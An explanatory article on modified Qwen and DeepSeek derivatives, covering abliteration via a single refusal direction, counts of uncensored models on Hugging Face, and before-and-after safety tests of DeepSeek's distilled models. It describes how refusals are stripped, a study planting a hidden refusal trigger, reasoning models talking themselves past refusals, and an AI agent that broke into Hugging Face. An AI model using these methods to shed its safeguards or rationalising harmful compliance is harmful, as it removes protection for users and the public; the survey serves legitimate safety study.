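# Safety of modified versions of Qwen and DeepSeek models

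## Open weights, derivatives and what safety tests measure

Qwen and DeepSeek are families of large language models, the kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Chinese technology group Alibaba makes Qwen, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek makes the models of the same name. Both companies publish the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what text a model produces for a given input.

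An open-weight model is one whose weights are public. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run it without asking the developer, change it and, under the permissive licences common in this field, share the changed version. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over copies that people run on their own computers.

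People share changed versions mainly through Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site where users store and download weights). A changed version is a derivative, and the model it started from is its parent. The original release is the set of weights as the developer published them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a survey of models with weakened safeguards on Hugging Face, found thousands of derivatives that are advertised as having them. A safety test of the original release therefore covers only one of many versions in circulation.

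### How derivatives arise

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Most people do it for ordinary reasons, such as improving a model's programming or teaching it specialist vocabulary. Others do it to remove refusals, which is cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to strip most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which studies public fine-tuned models and presents a way to repair them, treats this as a supply-chain risk because organisations load third-party models without knowing how their makers trained them.

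Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The names of distilled models can mislead. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, is a Qwen model from Alibaba that was trained further on outputs from its teacher, DeepSeek's R1.

Abliteration edits a model's weights, without retraining, so that the model largely stops refusing requests. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, and including a model without safeguards can weaken the merged model's safeguards. Quantization stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, for example 4 bits per number instead of 16. The quantized copy loses some accuracy but fits on a home computer. People usually quantize a model to make the file smaller, not to change what it will answer.

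One download can combine several of these changes. For example, one person may abliterate a distilled model and another may then quantize it. The label "uncensored" covers any derivative that its maker deliberately changed, by any method, to refuse less. Such a model answers the plain request, whereas a jailbreak is a prompt worded to trick an unchanged model into answering.

### Refusal and knowledge

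Developers first pretrain a chat model on an enormous body of text, which supplies nearly all of its knowledge, including whatever chemistry, biology and computer security the text contains. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, but leaves most of that knowledge in place. A derivative can therefore lose its refusals and keep the knowledge.

The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including four from the first Qwen generation. As a model reads text, it passes long lists of numbers from one layer to the next, and each list can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers subtracted the average position for harmless instructions from the average for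 harmful ones, which gave them one direction in that space. Suppressing activity along this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Abliteration uses this result by editing the weights to make the suppression permanent. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 7.0% of plain requests before the edit and 79.2% after it. The 72-billion-parameter version went from 8.5% to 78.0%. The larger model's scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects (77.2 before and 76.5 after), or on school mathematics problems (75.5 before and 76.3 after). However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether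 a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell consistently across the models, by 1.4 points for the largest Qwen. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics that models refuse.

They called their finding an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal as such. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using two Llama models (Meta's open-weight family) and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. They found a signal for how harmful the request is at the end of the user's words, and a signal for refusal slightly later, at the end of the formatting markers that follow. To separate the two, they asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no.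 Strengthening the harmfulness signal on harmless requests changed the answers to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left them at "No".

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness signal barely changed. An uncensored model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. The separation between this signal and refusal also helps explain over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The models internally represented the wrongly refused requests as harmless, so something other than the harmfulness signal triggered the refusals.

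*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, traces when a model's representation of moral content and its refusal mechanism form. It mainly studies OLMo-3, whose developer also publishes snapshots from the middle of training. The representation of moral content was complete by the end of pretraining. The refusal mechanism only faintly resembled anything in the pretrained model (a similarity of 0.155, where 1 means the same direction), which suggests that it came from post-training. Removing it from OLMo-3 cut the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero and left moral judgement nearly unchanged, at 0.73 against 0.75. The evidence for Qwen is weaker. Refusal and moral judgement also looked separate in Qwen2.5-7B, but by the smallest margin of the three models compared, and that margin depended on how the author scaled the data.

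Other studies have found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 (Google's open-weight family) and found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, along with cone-shaped regions in which every direction does so. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found that each had its own direction. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the models refuse more harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing the safety direction removed safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. An abliterated model can therefore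 still refuse some requests, so a count of its refusals has to separate safety refusals from requests it is unable to answer.

Abliteration changes more than refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models on a decision task that gave them nothing to refuse, and the unmodified versions never declined in 10,800 decisions. Removing refusals still shifted how optimistic the answers were in both model families tested, and it raised expressed confidence in one family and lowered it in the other. The paper attributes this difference to the parent models, since the same method produced all the derivatives. A parent's scores on unrelated tasks are therefore an approximate guide to its derivative's scores, and a poor one for some behaviours.

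### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Reports on the safety of modified models mix three quantities: compliance with harmful requests, over-refusal and dangerous capability. Testers measure compliance by counting how many requests the model answers when it should decline, and high compliance is what most people mean by an unsafe model. They measure over-refusal by sending harmless requests, often ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and counting the refusals. Dangerous capability is how correct and useful the model's help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack would be if it were willing to give it. A worst-case test measures this after removing the model's refusals, which could otherwise hide what it is able to do.

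A modified model can improve on one safety measure while getting worse on another. Han and Takahashi scored harmful compliance, help with cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability separately, and a single safety score would have hidden most of the changes they found in one derivative of a small Llama model. That derivative, fine-tuned for programming, scored 3.05 points worse than its parent on harmful compliance but 12.59 points better on over-refusal, meaning it refused fewer harmless requests. It also scored 12.37 points lower on general knowledge and reasoning.

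Readers most often confuse capability with compliance, partly because of the format of a popular test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both with the answer options and as open questions. The models refused many of the open questions, though Qwen3 refused much less often than Llama. With the options, they almost never refused, and they answered the questions they had previously refused about as accurately as the rest. A WMDP score therefore measures knowledge, so an original release with a high score may still refuse to help a misuser, and one that rarely complies may still have the knowledge to help.

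An answer that is not a refusal is not necessarily harmful. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested 42 models after refusal removal, using two classifiers to measure what share of the non-refused answers were harmful. Depending on the model, the share was 48.1% to 88.8% by one classifier and 15.8% to 75.9% by the other. Studies that count every non-refusal as a safety failure will therefore report higher figures than studies that count only harmful answers, even on identical outputs, and the choice of classifier also affects the results.

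### Compliance rate and judge models

The compliance rate, which some papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in part or in full. Sokhansanj tested models on 50 such requests and counted anything other than a partial or full answer as non-compliance, including nonsense and technical errors.

| Outcome | Parent | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6 | 34 |
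| Partial answer | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 40 | 10 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 1 |
| Compliance rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 39 of 50 = 78% |

The derivative complies with 78% of prompts and its parent with 20%, a difference of 58 percentage points. Percentage points are safer than ratios here. The derivative complies 3.9 times as often as its parent, but a rise from 2% to 8% is a similar ratio and would amount to only three prompts out of 50. If the tester counted only full answers, the rates would be 68% and 12%, a difference of 56 points.

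Results from small prompt sets also vary by chance. With 50 prompts, the 95% margin of error on each of these rates is about plus or minus 11 points, so a 6-point gap could be luck, while a 58-point gap is far outside that range. The sign of a difference also needs checking. Han and Takahashi subtract the derivative's score from the parent's on scales where higher is better, so a positive number in their tables means the derivative got worse.

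Safety tests can produce thousands of answers, too many to read by hand, so researchers use software to label which ones comply with the request. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" to detect refusals and used a separate classifier to detect harmful content. Many newer studies use a judge model, a language model that labels each answer based on the request and written instructions. Sokhansanj used a judge with six categories, then reduced them to compliant or not. Han and Takahashi take the majority vote of three judges. Judge models make mistakes, particularly when an answer opens with a warning and then helps anyway, so careful studies compare their labels with human ones.

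In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), two human annotators also disagreed on whether five of 200 answers were refusals. Because studies use different prompts, counting rules and judges, models with compliance rates of 40% in one study and 60% in another may be equally safe. A gap between a parent model and its derivative is stronger evidence when the same study tested both with the same prompts and judge.

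## How many modified versions exist and how people get them

Counts published in 2026 put the number of Qwen derivatives anywhere from about 113,000 to more than 300,000. They differ partly because people upload new derivatives every day, but more because sources disagree about what counts as a derivative. Counts of versions with weakened refusals are much smaller and use a cruder method, searching names and descriptions for telltale words.

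### Derivatives of every kind

Most open-weight models are distributed through Hugging Face, so its figures are the natural starting point. Hugging Face (2026) gave two totals for Qwen in a March post. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes a third from Hugging Face's August report, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the autumn edition, reports the newest total. Alibaba gave the press its own, much higher figure in August, which Fortune (2026) published.

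| Who counted | Published | What the figure covers | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 17 March 2026 | Models derived from the Qwen family | over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face | 17 March 2026 | Every model with a Qwen tag | over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research | August 2026 | Qwen-based models on the hub | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, quoted by Fortune | August 2026 | Alibaba's own total | over 300,000 |
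| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | 1 December 2026 | Models built on Qwen | over 170,000 |

The two March figures describe the same hub on the same day, but the looser rule nearly doubles the total. Alibaba's figure is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, a Spanish-language news article, notes that Alibaba's figure can include models adapted to particular tasks, models fine-tuned on new data, quantized copies and merges made by third parties. It might also include copies on other sites, such as Alibaba's own hub, ModelScope. Hugging Face's count is better for comparing developers because it also covers Alibaba's rivals.

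By that count, Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives in August as all of Meta's models, and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone. Google was second with 82,506, and Unsloth was third. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning, many of them Qwen models. A model fine-tuned from Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may be counted under Unsloth, which would make Qwen's total somewhat too low.

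Hugging Face put the growth at roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen repositories a day during the first seven months of 2026 (a repository is the folder on the hub that holds a model's files). The later totals roughly agree, since growth from 151,448 in mid-August to just over 170,000 at the end of November is about 170 a day. The March total fits less well, because the 38,000 or so additions between March and August would have taken at least six months at that pace, and only five passed. The March figure was probably either a little old when it was published or based on a slightly narrower counting rule.

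Qwen is the largest family on the hub, and its derivatives would be about 5% of the public models there. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of the August report, gives a total of 2.96 million, but that includes image, speech and search models that aren't chatbots.

Shares of new uploads better show what people now choose to modify. A Stanford analysis found that 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Uploads based on Alibaba and DeepSeek models had led since January.

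*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a stricter rule and reached a similar result. It tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and counted a derivative only if it had more than five downloads and its page named one of these models as its parent. It also left out copies repackaged for home computers. By this measure, Qwen was the parent of 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, while Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Chinese models as a group reached 70% that month, so nearly all the Chinese share was Qwen.

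The 69% probably overstates Qwen's usual share a little, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in the same month and people fine-tune a new model heavily just after its release. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share from May 2025 to March 2026 at 40% or more, growing slowly, with Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10% each. They also found that spam had got through their download filter and distorted the figures for June 2024. Neither problem changes the ranking, because Qwen leads the other families by a wide margin on both Hugging Face's count and theirs.

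DeepSeek's models have far fewer modified versions than Qwen's, largely for practical reasons. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen as a family of many models in a wide range of sizes, whereas DeepSeek is known for very large ones. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, far more than a home computer can hold, so few people can retrain it. DeepSeek's small distilled models, mostly built on Qwen or Llama, make the count less clear, because a person who fine-tunes one will normally list DeepSeek's version as the parent.

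### What the totals leave out

Copies make up a large part of any derivative count. The AI Wire summary lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format that lets ordinary computers run a model, often at reduced precision. Qwen's own team published only 54 of them. If Hugging Face counts every conversion as a derivative, they make up nearly a fifth of the August total. Many contain a model that someone else has already uploaded, at several levels of compression. For safety purposes, such a copy is not a new model in the way that a fine-tuned one is, although compression might still alter its behaviour.

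Most repositories also attract few users. In March Hugging Face estimated that about half of its models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The August summary puts the share of models below the same threshold at 85.6%. The two shares are hard to reconcile if they measure the same thing, but by either one a typical derivative is hardly used.

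Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand explain that any request for a model's files counts as a download, including requests from software that fetches the model automatically each time it runs a test. This inflates the counts, particularly for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once, store it and serve it to thousands of people.

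Download totals also depend on which models are counted. Fortune reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, or about 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million for Qwen in February 2026. Their count excludes several kinds of model, such as those that turn text into numbers for search engines, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Versions with safeguards removed

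*Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives the main count of deliberately weakened models. Sokhansanj wrote a program that searched Hugging Face for 18 words and word stems in model names, tags and descriptions, then discarded models that do not generate text. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads in total. Hugging Face gave no download figure for 837 of the repositories, so the true download total is higher.

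The repositories in the census made up only about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single original release, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the repositories in the census combined.

Llama was the most common parent, with 4,386 repositories, or about half. Qwen's second generation had 1,096 and its third had 429. DeepSeek had a modest presence. Qwen's share rose from 16.6% of repositories from before 1 March 2025 to 32.1% of later ones, and Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. Sokhansanj attributes Qwen's rise to the worldwide adoption of Chinese models, Qwen's strength in many languages and good documentation for fine-tuning. These explanations are plausible but could not be tested with the census data. They are also reasons to choose Qwen for any purpose, so the rise may reflect Qwen's growing share of all derivatives.

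The family labels are approximate because the program assigned each repository to a family from its name, tags and technical settings. Some uploaders conceal the parent model, and other developers have built models on Llama's published design, so some derivatives of those models could be counted as Llama. DeepSeek's distilled models can again fit two families.

The keyword method wrongly includes some models and misses others. Its keywords include "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed" as well as more obvious terms such as "uncensored". Many people build role-play models for fiction and games, and these may refuse to help with a crime as reliably as the models they were built from. Sokhansanj also kept doubtful cases to avoid missing anything. A sample of 20 models from the census complied with harmful requests far more often than unmodified models did, but the sample favoured models that looked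 deliberately changed, so it cannot show how many of the 8,608 have weakened safeguards.

Copies inflate this count, as they do the larger ones. At least 4,609 of the repositories (53.5%) contain GGUF files, and the most active account hosts 1,593 repositories. If one person abliterates a model and three others repackage the result, the census counts four repositories even though safeguards were removed only once. The number of distinct models with safeguards removed is therefore well below 8,608, but finding the exact number would require comparing the files.

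The method misses any weakened model that has no such label, such as a version of Qwen whose refusals were accidentally damaged when someone fine-tuned it on medical notes. The census also leaves out modified models that people keep private or post on other sites. Sokhansanj considers the other sites minor by comparison and notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope.

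A narrower count, reported in May 2026, put abliterated models at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. The two totals don't conflict, because the census also looked for models modified by other methods. They suggest that the practice kept growing after September 2025, although Sokhansanj had seen monthly additions begin to slow by then and had connected the slowdown to a shortage of notable new parent models. There has been no such shortage since, as Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B in August. According to 凤凰网, Qwen3.8-27B gained popularity faster after its release than any earlier model on the hub.

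More people build on Qwen than on any other model family, by a wide margin. Stripped models are a small part of the hub, despite claims that they dominate it or make up a large share. They were well under 1% of repositories in the only broad census, and even a generous allowance for unlabelled models would not raise that figure enough to make them a large share. In the same census, Llama had roughly three times as many stripped repositories as the second and third Qwen generations combined, so it does not support calling Qwen the most frequently stripped family. Qwen may well have overtaken Llama since, given the trend in new uploads, but the census ends too early to show it.

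### How people get them

People usually get a modified model by downloading a file. Some developers require people to log in or accept conditions before downloading the original model. As Sokhansanj points out, third parties who upload modified copies don't have to do the same, so people can download them without giving a name. Free programs can run the file on a laptop or desktop computer.

The most common model size in the census was about 8 billion parameters, with roughly 1,750 examples, and the most common repository size was 15.8 gigabytes. A mid-range gaming graphics card can hold a model of that size, and quantized copies can run on some phones. Although 47.5% of the repositories were labeled as quantized, they accounted for only 10.1% of downloads. People apparently prefer unquantized versions, but Sokhansanj took the labels from the descriptions and did not check the files.

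The 20 largest of the 1,303 accounts provide 85.8% of the recorded downloads, and the top five provide 60.6%. The largest provides 21.5% and seems to belong to one person. Most of the others also look like individuals or small groups who convert and upload models in bulk, although their names on the site do not establish who they are. A hub could in principle reach most of the traffic by dealing with a few dozen accounts, but the files would remain on the computers of everyone who had already downloaded them, and anyone could upload them again under a new name.

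People can also make their own modified versions. NPR and the Financial Times both reported in 2026 on automated tools that remove a model's refusals without requiring the user to understand the method. These tools make hub statistics a less reliable measure of how many modified versions exist, because people who modify a model at home don't need to publish it. The only visible trace is a download of the original release, which looks the same as any other download.

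People can also pay for access to stripped models that some companies host on their own computers, which requires neither a powerful machine nor technical skill. This route seems to be minor among mainstream providers. On 3 October 2025 Sokhansanj examined OpenRouter, a large service that gives customers access to models from many hosting companies, and found one uncensored model among the 529 on offer. That check would miss any business that sells uncensored models without listing them there. Download statistics also leave out hosted use, apart from the host's own copy.

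The operator of a paid hosting service has much the same control over its users as the developer of a closed model. Operators may not use that control, though, and those that advertise a lack of restrictions have a commercial reason not to.

### Evidence of misuse

Hub statistics measure requests for files, not how people use the files. The 43.1 million downloads in the census include repeat downloads, automated traffic and downloads by researchers who study these models. Hobbyists who want fiction without moralizing are probably also a large group, judging by the prominence of role-play, but nobody has surveyed them.

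Evidence of harm is thin by comparison. Sokhansanj cites a research team that used an uncensored model to produce basic malicious software and a more capable, safeguarded model to improve it into ransomware. A small uncensored Qwen model is less capable than the best closed systems, but this demonstration shows that weak and strong models can be useful in combination. It is little evidence of how often criminals do the same or whether they would have failed without the uncensored model. The paper's other examples of harm, such as fraudsters who imitate a victim's relatives, concern language models in general, and an unmodified model can often help with those if the request is worded innocently.

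The record is thin partly because this kind of misuse is hard to observe. When a model runs on a private computer, its developer has no logs to search, and a reader cannot tell from a phishing email which system wrote it. The small number of known cases could therefore mean that misuse is rare or that it is common but undetected, and the download figures cannot show which is true.

Some people also want models that refuse less for defensive work. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, its staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, according to The AI Wire. The staff finished the analysis on their own machines with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer. The episode shows that downloading a permissive model is weak evidence of bad intent, even when the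 user is working with malicious code. It does not justify abliteration itself, because GLM-5.2 had not been altered to remove its refusals.

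## Before-and-after tests of DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek made some of the best-known Qwen derivatives. In January 2025 it published R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before it answers), along with six much smaller models named DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Alibaba and Meta publish the models that DeepSeek started from, so testers can ask a distilled model and its original the same questions.

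### How DeepSeek made the six models

DeepSeek made its six distilled models by training existing models to imitate the reasoning style of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It started from four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. The distilled models contain none of R1's weights.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the series, describes how DeepSeek trained the distilled models. The company collected about 800,000 questions with worked answers. About 395,000 were mathematics problems and 211,000 were programming tasks, and for reasoning questions like these it kept only correct answers. Roughly 178,000 were general requests such as creative writing, open questions and role-play. DeepSeek fine-tuned each parent model with two or three passes over the whole set, without the reinforcement learning (training by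 reward) that had shaped R1. Even so, the smallest distilled model solved 28.9% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

R1 received its safety training in the last 400 steps of its final round of reinforcement learning. This training used rewards from a scoring model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. According to the paper's detailed account, the reasoning samples for distillation came from a snapshot of R1 saved after the first round, so the six distilled models learned mostly from a version that had not yet had this training. The general samples came partly from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, a related non-reasoning model. DeepSeek does not say whether they included safety examples.

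Alibaba and Meta usually publish both a base model, straight from pretraining, and an Instruct version that has also had post-training. DeepSeek's list of parent models names only one Instruct version, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which became the largest distilled model. The other five are listed without the suffix, which normally means the base version. If the list is exact, those five parents had never learned to refuse in post-training, and distillation cannot have removed refusals that the parents never had. A distilled model from one of these parents and the matching Instruct version are two descendants of the same base model, so only the 70-billion-parameter pair gives a strict before-and-after comparison.

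### All six models in Chinese

The fullest comparison comes from Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. The team, from the telecoms operator China Unicom, tested the six distilled models and the six Instruct versions it treated as their parents on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language safety test in two parts. The multiple-choice part measures whether a model recognises risky content in five areas, including discrimination, violation of values and infringement of rights. The other part contains risky questions about discrimination and values that a model should decline. The team recorded how often each model refused, how often it responded responsibly (declining and offering positive guidance) and how often its answer was harmful.

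Each cell gives the Instruct version's score and then the distilled model's, in percent.

| Model pair | Risky content recognised | Refused | Responsible response | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.50 → 54.44 | 58.96 → 58.96 | 49.24 → 47.08 | 15.77 → 7.13 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.01 → 66.50 | 64.15 → 60.48 | 62.20 → 49.03 | 7.13 → 3.02 |
| Llama 8B | 69.18 → 76.45 | 60.69 → 59.40 | 44.71 → 50.76 | 3.67 → 3.02 |
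| Qwen 14B | 91.64 → 81.88 | 63.93 → 59.40 | 63.71 → 50.54 | 0.00 → 1.30 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.68 → 82.13 | 63.71 → 62.85 | 63.28 → 52.70 | 0.00 → 0.86 |
| Llama 70B | 87.43 → 82.58 | 52.48 → 55.08 | 50.32 → 53.78 | 6.91 → 3.46 |

Refusal rates hardly changed, falling by an average of 1.29 percentage points after distillation. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 463 questions, which would make the drop about six questions per model. With a set that small, chance can move a single refusal rate by about 4.5 points either way, and only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate fell by that much.

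The clearest drop was in responsible responses, which fell by 13 points in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and by almost 11 in the 32-billion one. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The models still refused most of the questions they had refused before, but more often without offering any guidance. Recognition of risky content fell in four pairs, with the largest drop, 9.76 points, in the 14-billion Qwen. Discrimination was the weakest area. Every distilled model recognised it less well than its counterpart, and the 7-billion Qwen's accuracy dropped from 61.52% to 36.09%.

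Harmful answers became rarer in four pairs. In the two larger Qwen pairs, they rose from zero to about six for the 14-billion-parameter model and four for the 32-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally degrades safety. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that the distilled Qwen models recognise risk less well and decline less helpfully, while refusal rates barely change and harmful answers are rarer on average.

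By contrast, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the only model compared with its direct parent, mostly became safer after distillation. It refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers, although it was worse at recognising risky content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had little Chinese in their pretraining data and learned from the Chinese text in DeepSeek's samples. They offer a similar explanation for the gains in the small mathematics-focused Qwen models. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them, for example by repeating the questions in English.

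R1's own scores can be calculated from the study's averages for the six distilled models and for all seven R1 models. R1 had a refusal rate of about 67.6% (7 × 60.54 − 6 × 59.36), a harmful-answer rate of about 0.7% and a recognition score of about 71.4%. It refused more often than any of the distilled models and gave fewer harmful answers, although four of them did better on the multiple-choice part. Distillation did not fully pass on R1's tendency to refuse, so the distilled models' refusal scores should not be used as estimates of R1's.

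The harm rates are low partly because of the questions used. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave harmful answers to 1.3% of them, but it complied with 39% of harmful requests in a test that the next section describes.

### Retraining for safety

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the six distilled models and R1. They wrote about 50,000 training samples, a mixture of safety instructions and worked reasoning, and fine-tuned all the models' weights on them. They included the reasoning samples because safety data alone might have made the models worse at reasoning. The averages for the six distilled models were as follows.

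| Measure (%) | Instruct versions | Distilled | Distilled, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content recognised | 76.17 | 74.00 | 83.12 |
| Refused | 60.65 | 59.36 | 66.92 |
| Responsible response | 55.58 | 50.65 | 65.88 |
| Harmful answer | 5.58 | 3.13 | 1.55 |

Retraining more than made up for the average losses on every measure. R1 gained even more, with refusals up by 13.39 points and recognition up by 20.29. The paper's text gives the average gain in refusals across all seven models as 18.39 points, but its table shows a rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, which is 8.39 points.

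The models lost little ability. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost the most, 3.1 points, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen gained 1.1. On graduate-level science questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 points for R1 to a gain of 5.0 for the same Qwen model. Programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

The study did not test for over-refusal, so the models may also refuse harmless questions more often. The same research group built both the benchmark and the training data, which concentrate on the same subjects, such as discrimination. Gains on CHiSafetyBench may therefore overstate the gains on unfamiliar requests.

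Other safety retraining has reduced reasoning performance more. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on safe answers written by Qwen3-8B. Safety improved by 25.3%, but reasoning performance dropped notably, as it did whenever the study trained one model on another's answers. The study's explanation is that text from another model disturbs the trained model's own way of reasoning. *ThinkSafe* instead has each model write its own safe answers after being told that the request is harmful, and this left reasoning intact. Zhang and colleagues may have limited the same damage by mixing in reasoning samples, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different data and tests.

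### Why refusals may weaken

Some explanations have been tested by experiment, while others are only inferred from how the models were trained. The simplest is that most of the series never had much safety training, because DeepSeek probably began with base weights and took its reasoning samples from a snapshot of R1 that lacked safety training. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by repeating the distillation with Instruct models as the starting point, or with text from the finished R1, and comparing the results.

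Some evidence suggests that better samples alone would not have been enough. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained R1-Distill models on safe answers from the finished R1, but they still produced harmful responses. The researchers found five risky patterns in the reasoning behind the safe answers, including a lack of any attention to safety. A model trained on this text can learn the careless reasoning along with the safe answers. Filtering out every risky example would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers looked for ways to make R1 produce better reasoning.

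Distillation through text may also pass on refusals poorly. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers planted a hidden rule that made teacher models refuse almost every time they saw a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written outputs inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities for each possible next word could inherit much more. Knowledge useful for benchmarks passed easily through text, even when the text was only sequences of numbers. DeepSeek used written outputs, and its reasoning samples were overwhelmingly mathematics and code, where refusals are rare. However, the experiment tested planted triggers, and ordinary safety refusals may transfer differently.

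If the parent model refuses harmful requests, reasoning training can itself weaken those refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained on harmless reasoning problems complied more often with harmful requests. In their written reasoning, the models played down the harm in a request, for instance by assuming a benign purpose, and then answered it. The study attributes this to two changes: the models become more compliant in general after the training, and they perceive a request as less harmful as their reasoning proceeds. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples left the internal harmfulness signal almost unchanged. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data largely prevented the problem and preserved reasoning ability. Reasoning training is the best-tested explanation, but it fits the 70-billion-parameter Llama model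 better than the five models that probably started from base weights.

The refusals that remain can be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) held parts of a model's reasoning fixed and measured how the outcome changed. For some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning largely decided whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused, and similar opening sentences led consistently to opposite outcomes. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same teacher but a different parent model, showed the same pattern. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. The study warns that safety research on distilled models may not carry over to models with other training, and that includes R1 itself.

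### Other comparisons

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reached a harsher conclusion than the Chinese tests. It found that a distilled R1 model was less safe than its original in every safety test in the study, and it recommended further safety training after any reasoning distillation. It also found that the reasoning text can contain harmful material that does not reach the final answer. Testers who grade only final answers will miss this material, but anyone running an open-weight model can read it. The studies may disagree partly because of what they grade and partly because they use different languages and question sets.

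Hobbyists also train Qwen models on the outputs of closed models and publish the resulting models. Independent before-and-after safety tests of these community models seem to be lacking. The nearest evidence is from a laboratory experiment. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) fine-tuned open models, including Llama and Qwen models, on 28,190 refusals from o1-mini, a closed OpenAI reasoning model. The training was meant to make the models harder to jailbreak in several languages, but it made them less safe.

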